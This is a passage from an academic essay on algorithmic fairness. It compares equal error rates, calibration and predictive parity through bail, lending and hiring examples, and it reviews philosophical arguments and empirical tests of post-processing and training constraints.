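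The objection also applies to base-rate tracking, which compares average scores with the default rates of white and Black applicants as though those rates described each applicant. It applies to error rates as well. In section 2, 40% of the students who deserved an A got a B, but across the whole course the figure is 6 of 30, or 20%. Filbert belongs to both groups, and neither percentage is obviously his personal risk. Hu thinks simple cases hide this difficulty because the people in them have no traits other than a room or a section.

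A defender of group criteria can give up the claim about individuals. Race may matter because of its social role, even if it is not the best basis for estimating someone's risk. Hu thinks assurances about group averages offer little comfort to the people an algorithm scores. Such assurances still have some value for a group that has long borne more than its share of mistakes. However, error rates that are equal for Black and white defendants could differ greatly between young Black men and older Black women.

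### Error gaps as evidence

Even if a gap in error rates is not unfair in itself, it may be evidence of some other unfairness. Hedden allows that a gap could indicate that a predictor relies on group membership or on proxies for it. Long likewise treats a gap as a reason to look for miscalibration or for an injustice behind the difference in base rates.

Deborah Hellman gives error rates a larger role in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020), arguing that equal predictive accuracy bears on what to believe about a person, while error rates bear on how to treat people. Hellman looks at the ratio of the false-positive rate to the false-negative rate. If this ratio differs between groups, the decision-maker may be weighing the two kinds of mistake differently for each group. For COMPAS, the ratio is about 1.6 for Black defendants and 0.5 for white defendants, so mistakes tend to be too harsh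 for Black defendants and too lenient for white defendants.

But the ratio can differ between groups even when the weights are the same. In the earlier detention example, the court applies one threshold to everyone, and the ratio is 1 in group A and about 0.12 in group B. In the coin case, the ratio is 3 in room A and 1 in room B. These examples show why an unequal ratio can't prove unfairness, and Hellman presents it only as potential evidence.

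Fleisher extends this approach to all the statistical criteria. Fingerprints on a weapon are evidence of guilt even though a murderer can wear gloves and an innocent person's prints can be on a stolen knife. In the same way, an error gap can be evidence of unfairness even though some fair procedures have gaps and some unfair ones don't. Further information can weaken or outweigh the evidence, as when an auditor learns that a school deliberately gave more help to a group it had wronged. Fleisher denies that the gap itself contributes to the unfairness, because the same pattern of errors can result from deliberate discrimination or from an innocent process. On this view, changing the scores to close the gap may remove the evidence without correcting the unfairness.

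Fleisher thinks that in bail decisions, unequal false-positive rates outweigh the evidence of fairness that calibration provides, because false positives lead courts to jail people unnecessarily. But Fleisher accepts that a calibrated score will have unequal error rates when base rates differ, and attributes the difference in rearrest rates to unjust social conditions and possibly biased policing. The gap in COMPAS's false-positive rates is therefore better evidence of injustice in the wider society than of a defect in the software.

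A gap in error rates is stronger evidence of unfairness when a fair procedure would be less likely to produce it. Suppose an auditor initially thinks there is a 20% chance that a tool is unfair. If an unfair tool would have a large gap 80% of the time and a fair one only 5% of the time, finding the gap raises that chance to 80%. If base rates differ so much that those figures are instead 99% and 95%, finding the gap raises it only to about 21%.

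An error gap is therefore strong evidence when the auditor knows the true outcomes, has enough cases to rule out chance, and has no innocent explanation such as different base rates or different proportions of hard cases. Long's grading example has too few cases to rule out chance. If all 30 students who deserved an A had been equally likely to be misgraded, at least four of the six mistakes would have fallen on the ten students in section 2 about 8% of the time. The British face-matching test is much stronger evidence, because the testers knew the true outcomes and different rates of offending can't explain the gap.

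## Arguments that equally deserving people are owed equal protection from error

When a jury decides a criminal case, the defendant has already either committed the crime or not, and almost everyone agrees that an innocent defendant does not deserve conviction. The claim that equally deserving people are entitled to equal error rates should therefore be most plausible in criminal trials.

### Innocent defendants

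In 1992 police in Minneapolis watched a package of raw opium arrive at a flat rented by two brothers of Hmong ancestry. At the brothers' trial, an expert witness testified that 95% of opium smuggling cases in the area involved Hmong people, who made up 6% of the population. By those figures, a Hmong resident was nearly 300 times as likely as any other resident to be smuggling opium. The jury convicted both men, but an appeals court reversed the convictions because the prosecution had invited the jury to count their ancestry against them.

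Di Bello and O'Neil (2020), in *Profile Evidence, Fairness, and the Risks of Mistaken Convictions*, ask what is wrong with profile evidence if the statistics are accurate and the jury is not prejudiced. Some scholars answer that it weakens deterrence, because it counts against people whether or not they commit the crime. But the state owes deterrence to the public, so this doesn't explain how the evidence wrongs the defendant. Others say it treats the defendant as a member of a group and not as an individual. But a jury can rely on a generalisation and still consider everything that sets the defendant apart from it.

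Di Bello and O'Neil appeal instead to a right they call equal protection, under which an innocent defendant should not face a higher risk of mistaken conviction than other innocent defendants on comparably serious charges. The false-positive rate, P(convicted ∣ innocent), should therefore be the same for every type of defendant.

Di Bello and O'Neil support the right with an example. Guilty people without a college education are more likely to reoffend than guilty graduates, so wrongly acquitting them leads to more crime. A legislature that weighed only harms and benefits might therefore give defendants without a degree juries of six and graduates juries of twelve. Suppose that the reduction in crime justifies the smaller juries' extra risk of mistaken conviction, and that the legislature cares equally about everyone. An innocent defendant without a degree still seems to have a complaint.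 They conclude that the complaint must be comparative, since it depends on how the state treats innocent graduates.

Their argument against profile evidence then runs as follows:

1. Innocent defendants have a right to equal protection.
2. Lawmakers can know before any trial which types of people fit an incriminating profile.
3. If courts admit profile evidence, prosecutors will use it against defendants who fit a profile and can't use it against the others.
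4. Jurors who weigh evidence properly are more likely to convict when the evidence is stronger.
5. So admitting profile evidence exposes innocent people who fit a profile to a higher risk of conviction, which violates their right.

The right covers any type of person lawmakers can identify in advance, including people with a gene linked to violence, so it applies to many more groups than equalized odds normally does. But it covers only innocent people. Di Bello and O'Neil are less sure that guilty defendants have a right to equal chances of escaping conviction, so the argument supports only half of equalized odds.

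Di Bello and O'Neil's defense of other kinds of evidence includes a doubtful step. White eyewitnesses are 56% more likely than Black eyewitnesses to misidentify an innocent Black suspect. Di Bello and O'Neil reply that jurors should give less weight to less reliable testimony, and that this offsets the higher risk of misidentification, but it may not. Suppose the other evidence makes each defendant 70% likely to be guilty. Witnesses pick out 90% of guilty defendants, but they also pick out 10% of innocent white defendants and 20% of innocent Black defendants. A jury that weighs this correctly will think an identified white defendant 95% likely to be guilty and an identified Black defendant 91% likely. If it convicts anyone above 90%, it convicts 10% of the innocent white defendants and 20% of the innocent Black ones. If it requires 95%, it convicts 10% of the innocent white defendants and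 none of the innocent Black ones. Jurors who weigh testimony correctly can therefore leave the gap unchanged or reverse it, so equal protection may also require better identification procedures.

### From guilt to prediction

Premise 3 makes the argument hard to extend from trials to risk scores. A court that excludes profiles can still use fingerprints, witnesses and evidence of motive. A tool like COMPAS has little besides profiles, because it predicts what one person will do from the records of people with similar features. Taken literally, the argument would rule out such scores whatever their error rates.

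*Causal Equal Protection as Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) drops the ban on profiles but still requires that people not face uneven risks of misclassification because of their protected or socially salient characteristics. It allows a classifier to use a protected characteristic if doing so makes the risks more equal. *Profiling vs. Case-specific Evidence* (2026) questions whether profiles are evidence of guilt at all. If they aren't, courts have a simpler reason to exclude them, and the fact that courts do so lends less support to equal protection.

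Di Bello and O'Neil are cautious about extending the right beyond trials. When police stop people on the basis of a profile, they mistakenly stop more innocent members of the profiled group, but those people may also gain the most from less crime. This benefit can't justify unequal risks at trial, because an innocent defendant no longer gains from a higher risk of conviction. A bail hearing resembles a trial in this respect, since the defendant would rather be released however much the policy benefits the neighbourhood.

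The harder problem is that a bail hearing has no obvious counterpart to innocence. A future arrest can't show what a defendant deserves on the day of the hearing, so people who will not be rearrested may be the wrong group to protect.

### Qualifications that exist at the time of decision

The philosopher David Gray Grant avoids this problem by revising equalized odds to compare people who are equally qualified for a treatment when the decision is made. Some qualifications are categorical, such as whether a welfare applicant's income is below the legal limit. Others are dispositional, such as how likely a defendant is to commit a crime if released. Grant quotes the bank robber Willie Sutton, who wrote that he loved robbing banks and would be looking for the next job within a week or two. That disposition made Sutton dangerous at the time, whether or not he ever got the chance to rob another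 bank.

Let Q = 1 if a person is qualified in this sense. The criterion is then

P(D = 1 ∣ Q = q, A = a) = P(D = 1 ∣ Q = q, A = b), for q = 0 and for q = 1.

The probabilities are objective chances, so they depend on how the procedure works and not on what anyone believes about it. A person's qualification is fixed, but how the procedure classifies them can still be a matter of chance, for example because of how staff collect the data.

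This answers the case of the coins and rooms in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*. When the predictor makes its predictions, each coin has a bias but no outcome yet. The predictor labels all 22 people whose coins favour heads as heads people and all 18 others as tails people, so, judged by those biases, it makes no mistakes in either room. If the coins had already landed, the qualification would be categorical, but each coin's chance of showing heads would then be 0 or 1, and a label giving it as 0.75 would be false.

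The same answer applies to the infra-marginality example of the court and its two risk groups, provided the court knows each defendant's true risk. Real courts have only evidence about risk, and that evidence may be worse for some groups. Grant suggests that social marginalisation tends to produce evidence that qualified people are unqualified. For example, a defendant's unemployment may be a sign of risk in one neighbourhood but reflect a shortage of jobs in another.

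Suppose every defendant has a true risk of either 0.8 or 0.2, but the court can see only whether the defendant has a job. It detains everyone who is out of work, because their average risk is above 0.5 in both groups:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk, out of work (detained) | 40 | 40 |
| Low-risk, out of work (detained) | 20 | 5 |
| Low-risk, in work (released) | 40 | 55 |
| Share of low-risk people detained | 20 of 60, or 33% | 5 of 60, or 8% |
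| False-positive rate by rearrest | 43% | 21% |

Low-risk people in A are four times as likely to be in jail as those in B. The court applies the same rule to both groups and its evidence is sound on average, but the procedure is unfair by Grant's criterion. That conclusion seems better here than in the coin case, since low-risk people in A are no more dangerous than those in B but go to jail more often because work is scarcer where they live.

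The criterion is hard to apply, though. Even if the court learned what every detained person would have done, its records would give only the last row of the table. An error gap measured by rearrest can appear when low-risk people face equal risks of error, as in the infra-marginality example, or when they face very unequal ones, as here. An audit of error rates therefore can't by itself show whether a court meets the criterion. Grant accepts that decision-makers can't always tell whether they are being fair. This is a reasonable position, since a jury can also convict an innocent person without any way of knowing it. The revised criterion also still conflicts with calibration in most cases where groups differ in how many of their members are qualified.

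Grant supports the criterion with judgements about cases and leaves open why fairness requires it. *What's Wrong with Machine Bias* (Castro 2019) provides one possible reason, for recidivism in particular. Castro starts from the fact that the tools courts use for bail, parole and sentencing reproduce patterns of wrongful discrimination, and treats unequal error rates as evidence of unfairness. This would help explain why a gap seems worse when the group that suffers more mistakes is already marginalised, and why few people object when a caving club wrongly turns away more men than women. But if the wrong comes from past discrimination, this reason doesn't support equal error rates for every group, and adjusting a threshold to equalise them leaves the discrimination in the data.

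### Fairness as comparative desert

Another possible foundation is the idea that fairness just is comparative desert, so people are treated unfairly when others who are no more deserving fare better. The clearest example is two equally qualified applicants, only one of whom gets the job.

The firm in the hiring example has 70 qualified applicants, accepts 56 of them and rejects 14. Each rejected applicant was treated worse than 56 equally deserving people, which makes 14 × 56, or 784, unequal pairs. Suppose that all 14 rejections fall on group B. The firm then accepts every qualified applicant in A and only 6 of the 20 in B, so the false-negative rates are 0% and 70%, but there are still 784 unequal pairs.

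Comparative desert between individuals therefore explains why every mistake is unfair to someone, but not why the distribution of mistakes between groups matters. It would also favour rejecting everyone, since then no two equally deserving people would be treated differently. Justifying equal error rates requires a further claim, either that unequal treatment is worse when it follows group lines or that people are entitled to equal risks of being treated worse than they deserve. Di Bello and O'Neil argue for the second claim.

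### Equal claims and equal chances

The philosopher John Broome has a theory of why equal risks matter. He holds that fairness requires satisfying people's claims in proportion to how strong those claims are. A claim is a reason to give someone a good because it is owed to that person. If two patients have equal claims to a single kidney, a hospital can't satisfy both claims equally without wasting the kidney. A lottery gives each patient an equal chance, which partly makes up for the unfairness of giving the kidney to only one.

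In *The Fairness in Algorithmic Fairness* (2023), Sune Holm applies this theory to classifiers. Holm argues that the competing statistical criteria all require equal chances for people with equal claims, and differ only in what gives someone a claim. Suppose doctors use an algorithm to decide which diabetic patients should see an eye specialist. Fairness requires equal false-negative rates if having the eye disease gives a patient a claim to the appointment, and equal predictive values if being classified as ill does. Holm favours equal error rates because claims usually depend on what is true of people rather than on what someone predicts about them.

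Castro and Loi, in *The Fair Chances in Algorithmic Fairness*, reply that equal rates between groups don't give individuals equal chances. Take 200 defendants who would not be rearrested, 50 in each cell below, and suppose a tool wrongly flags these shares of them:

| | Men | Women | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 10% | 30% | 20% |
| White | 30% | 10% | 20% |
| Average | 20% | 20% | |

The false-positive rates are equal by race and equal by sex, but a Black woman is three times as likely as a Black man to be flagged. Thirty percent of the Black women are flagged, but a particular Black woman's chance may not be 30%, because most software gives the same output for the same inputs. Once the data are entered, 15 of the 50 Black women are certain to be flagged and the other 35 are certain not to be.

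Methods for equalizing error rates can make individual chances even less equal. Small, Sokol and colleagues point out in *Equalised Odds Is Not Equal Individual Odds* that some methods assign probabilities that jump at certain scores, so two people with almost the same score can have very different chances of a favourable decision.

Castro and Loi's objection defeats Holm's argument as it stands, but the part about certainty also casts doubt on the fairness of lotteries. If a computer uses a fixed sequence of digits to pick who gets a kidney, the winner is certain in advance. Castro, in *Broomean(ish) Algorithmic Fairness?*, agrees that such a lottery can still be fair, because what matters is that nobody wins for the wrong reason, such as having friends at the hospital. Castro therefore turns to counterfactual fairness, which asks whether a decision would have changed if an irrelevant fact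 about the person had been different.

In one example, a law school predicts applicants' grades and admits anyone above 3.7. A white man of average ability and diligence has a college average of 3.5 and a test score of 150, so the school predicts a grade of 3.8 and admits him. Suppose that a Black woman with the same ability and diligence would have had an average of 3.0 and a test score of 145, because of obstacles he didn't face. The school would predict a grade of 3.5 and reject her. If only ability and diligence give anyone a claim to a place, the school treats equal claims unequally. On this view, group error rates are useful as evidence that race or sex is influencing decisions, but equal rates are not the goal.

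Castro also thinks it matters how easily a person who was misjudged could have been judged correctly. A school that relied only on parents' education might make as many mistakes as one that relied on test scores. But a good applicant who was rejected after a bad day at the test could easily have done better, while a good applicant whose parents left school early would be rejected by the first school every time.

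Another way to repair Holm's argument is to measure risk by what lawmakers can reasonably know when they write the rules, as Di Bello and O'Neil do. They allow that trials might be deterministic, with every defendant certain to be convicted or certain to be acquitted, but still hold that the state is impartial only if the risks are equal on the information it has. On this view, group rates do bear on individuals. If lawmakers know only that a future innocent defendant is Black, the rate for innocent Black defendants is their best estimate of that defendant's risk. But they also know that the defendant might be a Black woman, so they have to look at smaller groups as well, and the tool in the table fails on this view.

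The principle of fair equality of chances, from Loi, Herlitz and Heidari's *Fair equality of chances for prediction-based decisions*, avoids the difficulty because it compares only average prospects across groups. But it gives people a weaker complaint, since a Black woman in the example can't object on grounds of race or sex taken separately.

### Fairness without algorithms

Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, gives an example from hiring. Because of past discrimination, 180 of 500 male applicants for a job are qualified, but only 20 of 500 female applicants are. A hiring committee correctly assesses 90% of qualified applicants and 90% of unqualified ones, whatever their sex. Of the 194 men it judges qualified, 162 (84%) really are, compared with only 18 (27%) of the 66 women it judges qualified.

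This committee would pass a field test like Bertrand and Mullainathan's, because changing a man's name to a woman's on an application would make no difference. Most people would say that it treats men and women fairly, although its verdicts violate predictive parity. Lippert-Rasmussen argues that fairness doesn't require calibration in court either. If a committee and a computer reached the same verdict on every applicant, it would be strange for only the people the computer rejected to have a complaint. It also doesn't seem to matter whether the decision-maker is a state or a private firm, or whether the decision imposes a harm or withholds a benefit.

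The example also shows how insisting on the meaning of a prediction could harm qualified women. A firm that took sex into account when estimating people's chances of being qualified, and hired only those with at least a 50% chance, would hire all 194 men and none of the 66 women. The 18 qualified women would be turned down because so few other women had been able to gain experience.

However, the comparison is a weak argument for equal error rates. The court in the infra-marginality example passes the same test as the hiring committee, since it would make the same decision if a defendant moved from one group to the other with the same risk. Yet its error rates are unequal. If passing the test is enough for fairness, neither calibration nor equal error rates can be necessary. *Algorithmic and Non-Algorithmic Fairness* (Lippert-Rasmussen 2024) allows for this possibility.

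Lippert-Rasmussen's reply to Long's argument about preferring another group has a similar limit. An unqualified man has no reason to wish he were a woman, because the committee would be just as likely to accept him by mistake. By Long's reasoning, he therefore can't complain about the unequal predictive values. This shows that Long can't use the argument against equal error rates while insisting on calibration, but it isn't a positive reason to equalize errors.

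### Hinsch's single criterion

Hinsch (2026) argues instead, in *Framing Computational Fairness and Non-Discrimination*, that procedural fairness has exactly one formal criterion: positive predictions must be correct equally often in every group, and so must negative predictions. Hinsch measured fairness by error rates in an earlier chapter, *Differences That Make a Difference*, but now calls that a mistake.

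Hinsch's main argument is that a false-positive rate gives the risk of error for people known to be harmless, and nobody would use a risk score on them. For someone whose outcome is unknown, the risk of becoming a false positive is the false-positive rate multiplied by the share of people who are harmless. Hinsch finds even this inadequate because it ignores the classifier's result. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap held that a sound estimate of probability must use all the available evidence. Once someone has been classified as positive, following this rule means using the share of positive predictions that are wrong.

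The infra-marginality example separates these quantities:

| Chance of wrongful detention for | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| A defendant about whom the court knows only the group | 10% | 4% |
| A defendant whom the court has classified as high-risk | 20% | 20% |
| A defendant who would not be rearrested | 20% | 5.9% |

The court fully satisfies Hinsch's criterion, since 80% of its negative predictions are also correct in each group. But Carnap's principle is to use whatever estimate fits the evidence at the time, so it doesn't single out the middle row. Someone deciding whether to adopt the procedure would use the first row, where the groups' risks are unequal, because the court hasn't classified anyone yet.

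Hinsch considers an airline passenger who knows that he isn't carrying a bomb. The passenger can calculate his risk of a false alarm from the false-positive rate, but the security staff can't, because they don't know whether he is telling the truth. Hinsch argues that we can't always require people to act on what others know about themselves. He is right, but equal protection doesn't require them to. Lawmakers never know which defendants are innocent, but they know that every group will include some, and they can choose rules that expose those people to similar risks.

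Hinsch also argues that error rates can differ just because base rates do, so a gap doesn't prove bias, while predictive values show whether the model tracks the base rates fairly. But predictive values can mislead in the same way, as in the earlier example of police who apply a harsher standard to one group of drivers and still find contraband on more of them. Hinsch still thinks unequal error rates raise questions of distributive justice, such as whether women end up with too few senior positions and whether a refusal of credit harms poor people more. The disagreement is partly about whether to call such a gap unfair or unjust.

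### Where the case is strongest

The argument from equal protection gives equal error rates the most support. Unlike comparative desert between individuals, it explains why the group matters, and it doesn't assume that each person's chance of error equals the group's rate. Its main weakness is that it rests on an intuition about juries of six and twelve. Someone who thinks reducing crime can justify unequal risks for innocent people will not share that intuition.

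The argument applies most clearly when the fact that gives people a claim exists at the time of the decision and someone can establish it independently. British police searches of custody photographs are a good example. Whether two photographs show the same person doesn't depend on the future, and the police can reduce the risk of a false match by buying better software. Amsterdam's welfare applicants nearly fit, since an application is either in order or not when the city receives it, but the city's labels recorded only its caseworkers' opinions.

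For bail, the argument is much weaker if the outcome is a later arrest. It is somewhat stronger if Grant is right that defendants can have an equal claim to release because they are equally low-risk on the day of the hearing. In that case, the error rates that ought to be equal are those among low-risk people, which no court can observe directly.

Even where equal protection applies, it isn't always the most important consideration. Di Bello and O'Neil discuss a defendant with a degree who wants to tell the jury that graduates rarely commit the crime. Admitting this evidence lowers innocent graduates' risk of wrongful conviction and leaves innocent defendants without degrees comparatively worse off. Di Bello and O'Neil accept that this is unfair, but think courts should arguably admit the evidence anyway, because graduates also have a right to any protection whose benefits outweigh its harms.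 The same reasoning counts against equalizing error rates by making more mistakes about the better-protected group. For example, Baumann and Heitz's adjusted thresholds would send additional harmless white defendants to jail, and these defendants could object that the court had exposed them to an avoidable risk.

Equal protection from error also does not help people whom an injustice has kept from becoming qualified. *Fairness and Machine Fairness* warns that equalized odds is liable to miss this kind of unfairness. Lippert-Rasmussen's committee protects qualified women and qualified men from error equally well, but past discrimination has left few women qualified.

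## Experiments that force error rates to be equal

If equally deserving people are entitled to equal error rates, the simplest way for a bank or a court to provide them is to keep the model and its scores and change only the decisions based on them. Engineers call this post-processing, and Hardt and colleagues described the standard method in 2016.

### Adjusting decisions after prediction

Suppose a bank scores loan applicants as high, middle or low. Each of two groups has 100 applicants, of whom 50 would repay and 50 would default. The table shows how many repayers and defaulters get a loan at each threshold, with the true-positive and false-positive rates in brackets.

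| Lowest score that gets a loan | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| High | 30 repayers, 5 defaulters (60%, 10%) | 30 repayers, 10 defaulters (60%, 20%) |
| Middle | 45 repayers, 15 defaulters (90%, 30%) | 40 repayers, 26 defaulters (80%, 52%) |
| Low | 50 repayers, 50 defaulters (100%, 100%) | 50 repayers, 50 defaulters (100%, 100%) |

If refusing a repayer costs the bank as much as lending to a defaulter, it will lend to people with high or middle scores in A but only to those with high scores in B. It then makes 20 mistakes in A and 30 in B, and a repayer has a 90% chance of a loan in A but a 60% chance in B.

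To equalize the odds, the bank first plots each group's true-positive rate against its false-positive rate at every threshold, which gives the group's ROC curve. The bank can also reach any point on a straight line between two points on a curve by randomly choosing which of the two thresholds to apply to each applicant. Each group therefore has a region of reachable points between its curve and the diagonal line that represents lending at random.

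Next, the bank finds the points it can reach in both groups. The scores predict repayment better in A, so B's curve is below A's everywhere and the shared region is B's region. The cheapest point in it has a true-positive rate of 60% and a false-positive rate of 20%. In B, the bank reaches this point by lending to everyone with a high score.

No single threshold gives these rates in A, so the bank has to choose at random between two. It applies the middle threshold with a probability of two-thirds and otherwise refuses the applicant. In effect, it turns away a random third of the people in A with high or middle scores, which leaves 30 repayers and 10 defaulters with loans, as in B. Mistakes in A rise from 20 to 30. Fifteen more repayers in A go without a loan, and nobody in B gains one.

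Equal opportunity is easier to achieve because only the true-positive rates have to match. The bank can lend to people with high scores in both groups without using a lottery, and it makes 55 mistakes in total instead of 60.

The method needs only the scores, groups and outcomes, so a bank can use it on scores it buys from another company. If the bank has only yes-or-no recommendations, it sets four probabilities of approval instead, one for each combination of group and recommendation. Hardt and colleagues prove that if the original score is close to the best possible one, the adjusted decisions are close to the best possible decisions with equal error rates. But they assume the bank knows the true rates in each group, which in practice it has to estimate from a sample.

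### Early estimates of the cost

Hardt and colleagues tried the method on 301,536 American credit scores from 2003. They counted people as defaulters if they fell at least 90 days behind on any account in the following 18 to 24 months. Their imaginary lender breaks even on applicants with an 82% chance of not defaulting, so a loan to a defaulter costs it about 4.6 times as much as refusing a repayer. They compared five rules for lending to Asian, Black, Hispanic and white applicants:

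| Rule | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|
| The most profitable threshold for each group | 100% |
| One threshold for everyone | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | 92.8% |
| Equalized odds | 80.2% |
| Demographic parity | 69.8% |

With one threshold for everyone, Black applicants who would not default were much less likely to qualify than white or Asian ones. Requiring equal opportunity removed this gap and reduced profit by about 7%. Requiring equalized odds reduced profit by almost three times as much, because the scores were most accurate for white applicants and the lender could no longer take advantage of that. It also made lending more cautious, so in every group, people who would not default found it slightly harder to get a loan.

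No lender followed these rules, and the profits depend on the assumed break-even point. The outcome is also default on any account, which is much more common than default on a new loan. At the usual cutoff for good loan terms, the default rate was 18% for any account and about 2% for new loans.

Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, estimated how much equal false-positive rates would reduce public safety. They used ProPublica's records of 3,377 Black and white defendants in Broward County to train their own model to predict rearrest for violent crime without using race. In every comparison, they held the share of defendants detained at 30%. They chose the thresholds on a random 70% of the data, measured the results on the rest, and averaged over 100 such splits.

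A court using a single risk threshold would detain 32% of the Black defendants who had no later arrest for violence and 14% of the white ones. To equalize these rates without changing the number of people in jail, the court would have to release some higher-risk Black defendants and detain some lower-risk white defendants. Corbett-Davies and colleagues estimated that this would increase violent crime by released defendants by 7%. About 14% of those in jail would be people the single threshold would have released.

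They also proved that the safest way to equalize false-positive rates is to use a separate risk threshold for each group. Suppose a court detains ten people with a 10% risk of committing a crime while releasing people in the same group with a 50% risk. On average, nine of the ten are harmless. The court could free all ten and instead detain 18 of the higher-risk people, nine of whom would also be harmless on average. The false-positive rate would stay the same, but the court would prevent nine crimes instead of one. The same argument applies whenever a court detains someone less risky than a person it releases from the same group.

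The 7% figure is based on recorded arrests for violence and compares equal error rates with a rule designed only to maximize safety. It leaves out any long-term effects of jailing more people from one group. The sample also includes too many people with a new arrest, for the reason Barenstein found in ProPublica's data, but it is unclear how much this changes the figure.

Baumann and Heitz equalized false-positive rates in the COMPAS data and lost only 0.6 percentage points of accuracy. This result is compatible with the Broward estimate because they used any rearrest as the outcome and didn't fix the number of detainees. Accuracy also counts a wrongly jailed defendant and a missed crime as the same kind of mistake, while the Broward estimate counts only the crimes.

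### Building the constraint into training

A model normally learns by minimizing its prediction error. Engineers can add a penalty for inequality, so that it minimizes

prediction error + λ × gap in error rates,

where a larger λ gives equality more weight. Another approach trains a second model to guess people's group from the first model's predictions, and penalizes the first model whenever the guess is right. Engineers can also change the training data beforehand, as Amsterdam did when it reweighted its old cases.

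Training constraints require access to the training process, which a bank that buys its scores may not have. But with them, the bank may not need to know an applicant's group when it makes a decision, as it would with group thresholds. They could also, in principle, produce better scores, while post-processing can only use the information already in the scores, as *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) points out.

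*Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* compares 11,000 models on tables of American census and health survey data, with tasks such as predicting income. At every size of gap in error rates between groups, the simpler method of adjusting the outputs of the single most accurate model matched or beat all the others, within the margin of error. Earlier studies had often compared a constrained model with one built on a weaker base model, or a model with nearly equal error rates with one whose error rates were exactly equal. To avoid these mismatches, the experiment "unprocesses" each constrained model by choosing the thresholds that make its decisions as accurate as possible, and then compares the accuracy of the underlying scores.

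In one example from the experiment, allowing the error rates to differ by five percentage points made random decisions unnecessary.

### Whether equality survives on new data

One advantage of equal error rates is that they stay equal if the groups' base rates change but nothing else does, as *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) proves. Suppose a recession cuts the number of repayers in B from 50 to 25, but repayers and defaulters have the same spread of scores as before. The bank still lends to 60% of the repayers and 20% of the defaulters, so equalized odds still holds. Predictive parity does not, because the share of B's borrowers who repay falls from 75% to 50%.

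The condition is strict and fails if defaulters start to look more like repayers, for example because a factory closes and people with good records lose their jobs. The theorem also concerns true rates, so it doesn't apply to a bank whose rates were equal only in the sample it used to choose its thresholds. *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity* (2022), a study of American tax audits, notes that *Fairlearn*, a widely used software toolkit, guarantees equality only on average and only on the training data.

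Constraints applied during training can also leave larger gaps between groups on new people than on the people in the training data. *Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2025) found this when it applied several such constraints to the COMPAS data, with men and women as the groups. The gaps grew most when there were few training examples.

The most direct recent test is Narla's *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026). Narla applied Fairlearn's version of the Hardt method to eight prediction tasks and measured the results on separate test data. The table shows the gap in error rates, in percentage points, between the most and least favoured groups for two common kinds of model that combine many decision trees.

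| Data | Gradient boosting, before and after | Random forest, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Law students passing the bar exam, by race | 51.8 → 1.6 | 52.4 → 47.2 |
| School maths results, by sex | 31.4 → 11.4 | 26.3 → 18.0 |
| Use of health care, by race | 5.6 → 3.9 | 5.3 → 7.1 |
| Consumer loans, by income | 5.3 → 4.9 | Not tested |
| Farm loans, by type of business | 7.3 → 17.7 | Not tested |

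The gap shrank in 15 of the 21 combinations of task and model and grew in the other 6. Of the 14 gaps that began above ten points, only four ended below ten, all on the law school data. Tiny groups distort some of these figures. The COMPAS test data, for example, included only seven Asian defendants and one Native American defendant, so a single decision could greatly change the measured gap.

Some of the other failures occur because a random forest can almost memorize its training data, so thresholds that look right for those people may be wrong for anyone else. In a test of demographic parity on the school data, Narla found that the adjustment widened the gap from 24 points to 36. Choosing the thresholds on data the model had not seen reduced the gap to less than one point. For the other two kinds of model, doing this made the improvements smaller.

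Accuracy losses varied just as much. With demographic parity, they ranged from zero to 16 percentage points, but Narla had also changed what the thresholds were meant to maximize, so parity did not cause the whole loss. Equalized-odds post-processing gave steadier results in *Where to Intervene?* (2026), a benchmark that uses artificial records designed to protect people's privacy. It consistently reduced gaps with a limited loss of performance, but the calibrated variant that Pleiss and colleagues had called unsatisfactory was erratic.

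These tests suggest that post-processing works best when the initial gap in error rates is large, each group has many people, and someone checks the thresholds on new cases. These conditions don't guarantee equal error rates once a system is in use, as Amsterdam found.

### Random decisions

A method can give a group the right error rate and still treat individual members in ways that are hard to defend. In the loan example, two applicants in A can have identical records and high scores and both be sure to repay, yet one gets a loan and the other doesn't because of a random number.

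Small and colleagues use real credit scores to show how strange the results can be. In their example, white applicants with scores from 25 to 49.5 all had a 50% chance of a loan, even though those at the bottom of this range were 6.6 times as likely to default as those at the top. An applicant with a score of 24.5 had no chance, despite being almost exactly as risky as someone with a score of 25. Some Black applicants had a 97.2% chance, which no white applicant had.

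Their solution replaces the flat range with a smooth curve, so that an applicant's chance of a loan rises with the score. They report that this preserves equalized odds and accuracy on credit and COMPAS data. The curve removes the sudden jumps, but two identical applicants can still get different decisions.

*Are There Exceptions to Goodhart's Law?* (Weerts, Royakkers and Pechenizkiy, 2022) examines whether such lotteries can be justified. One objection is that a decision-maker should be able to give a reason for each decision, especially when the stakes are high. The Hardt method partly meets this objection because it randomizes only between two thresholds, where the right decision may be uncertain anyway. But the method doesn't limit how far apart the thresholds can be. In the loan example, the lottery covers everyone in A with a high or middle score, including people with an 86% chance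 of repaying.

A lottery for a scarce good, such as Broome's single kidney, is easier to defend because someone has to go without. The bank has no such shortage, and by using a lottery it refuses loans it could profitably make.

### Different thresholds for different groups

Using separate thresholds avoids lotteries, but it treats people with the same estimated risk differently. Whether those people are equally deserving depends on whether desert is based on their risk at the time of the decision or on what they would later do.

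Separate thresholds for each group can also correct for biased scores. Weerts and colleagues imagine a firm whose managers mark down every employee from one group by about the same amount. A single threshold would require more actual ability from that group, and lowering the group's threshold by the size of the bias would restore equal treatment. But an algorithm that chooses thresholds to equalize error rates doesn't estimate the size of the bias, and it uses the same biased records to measure errors.

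Hardt and colleagues acknowledge a related limit. They describe two situations with identical statistics, so nobody can tell them apart using only the outcomes, groups and scores. In one, a lender improves its predictions by using a fact closely tied to race, such as the language applicants speak at home. Equalizing the odds requires it to stop using that fact, which seems fair. In the other, the lender uses only wealth, which directly affects people's ability to repay. Equalizing the odds then requires adjusting the scores by race, so that equally wealthy applicants of different races get different scores.

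### Levelling down

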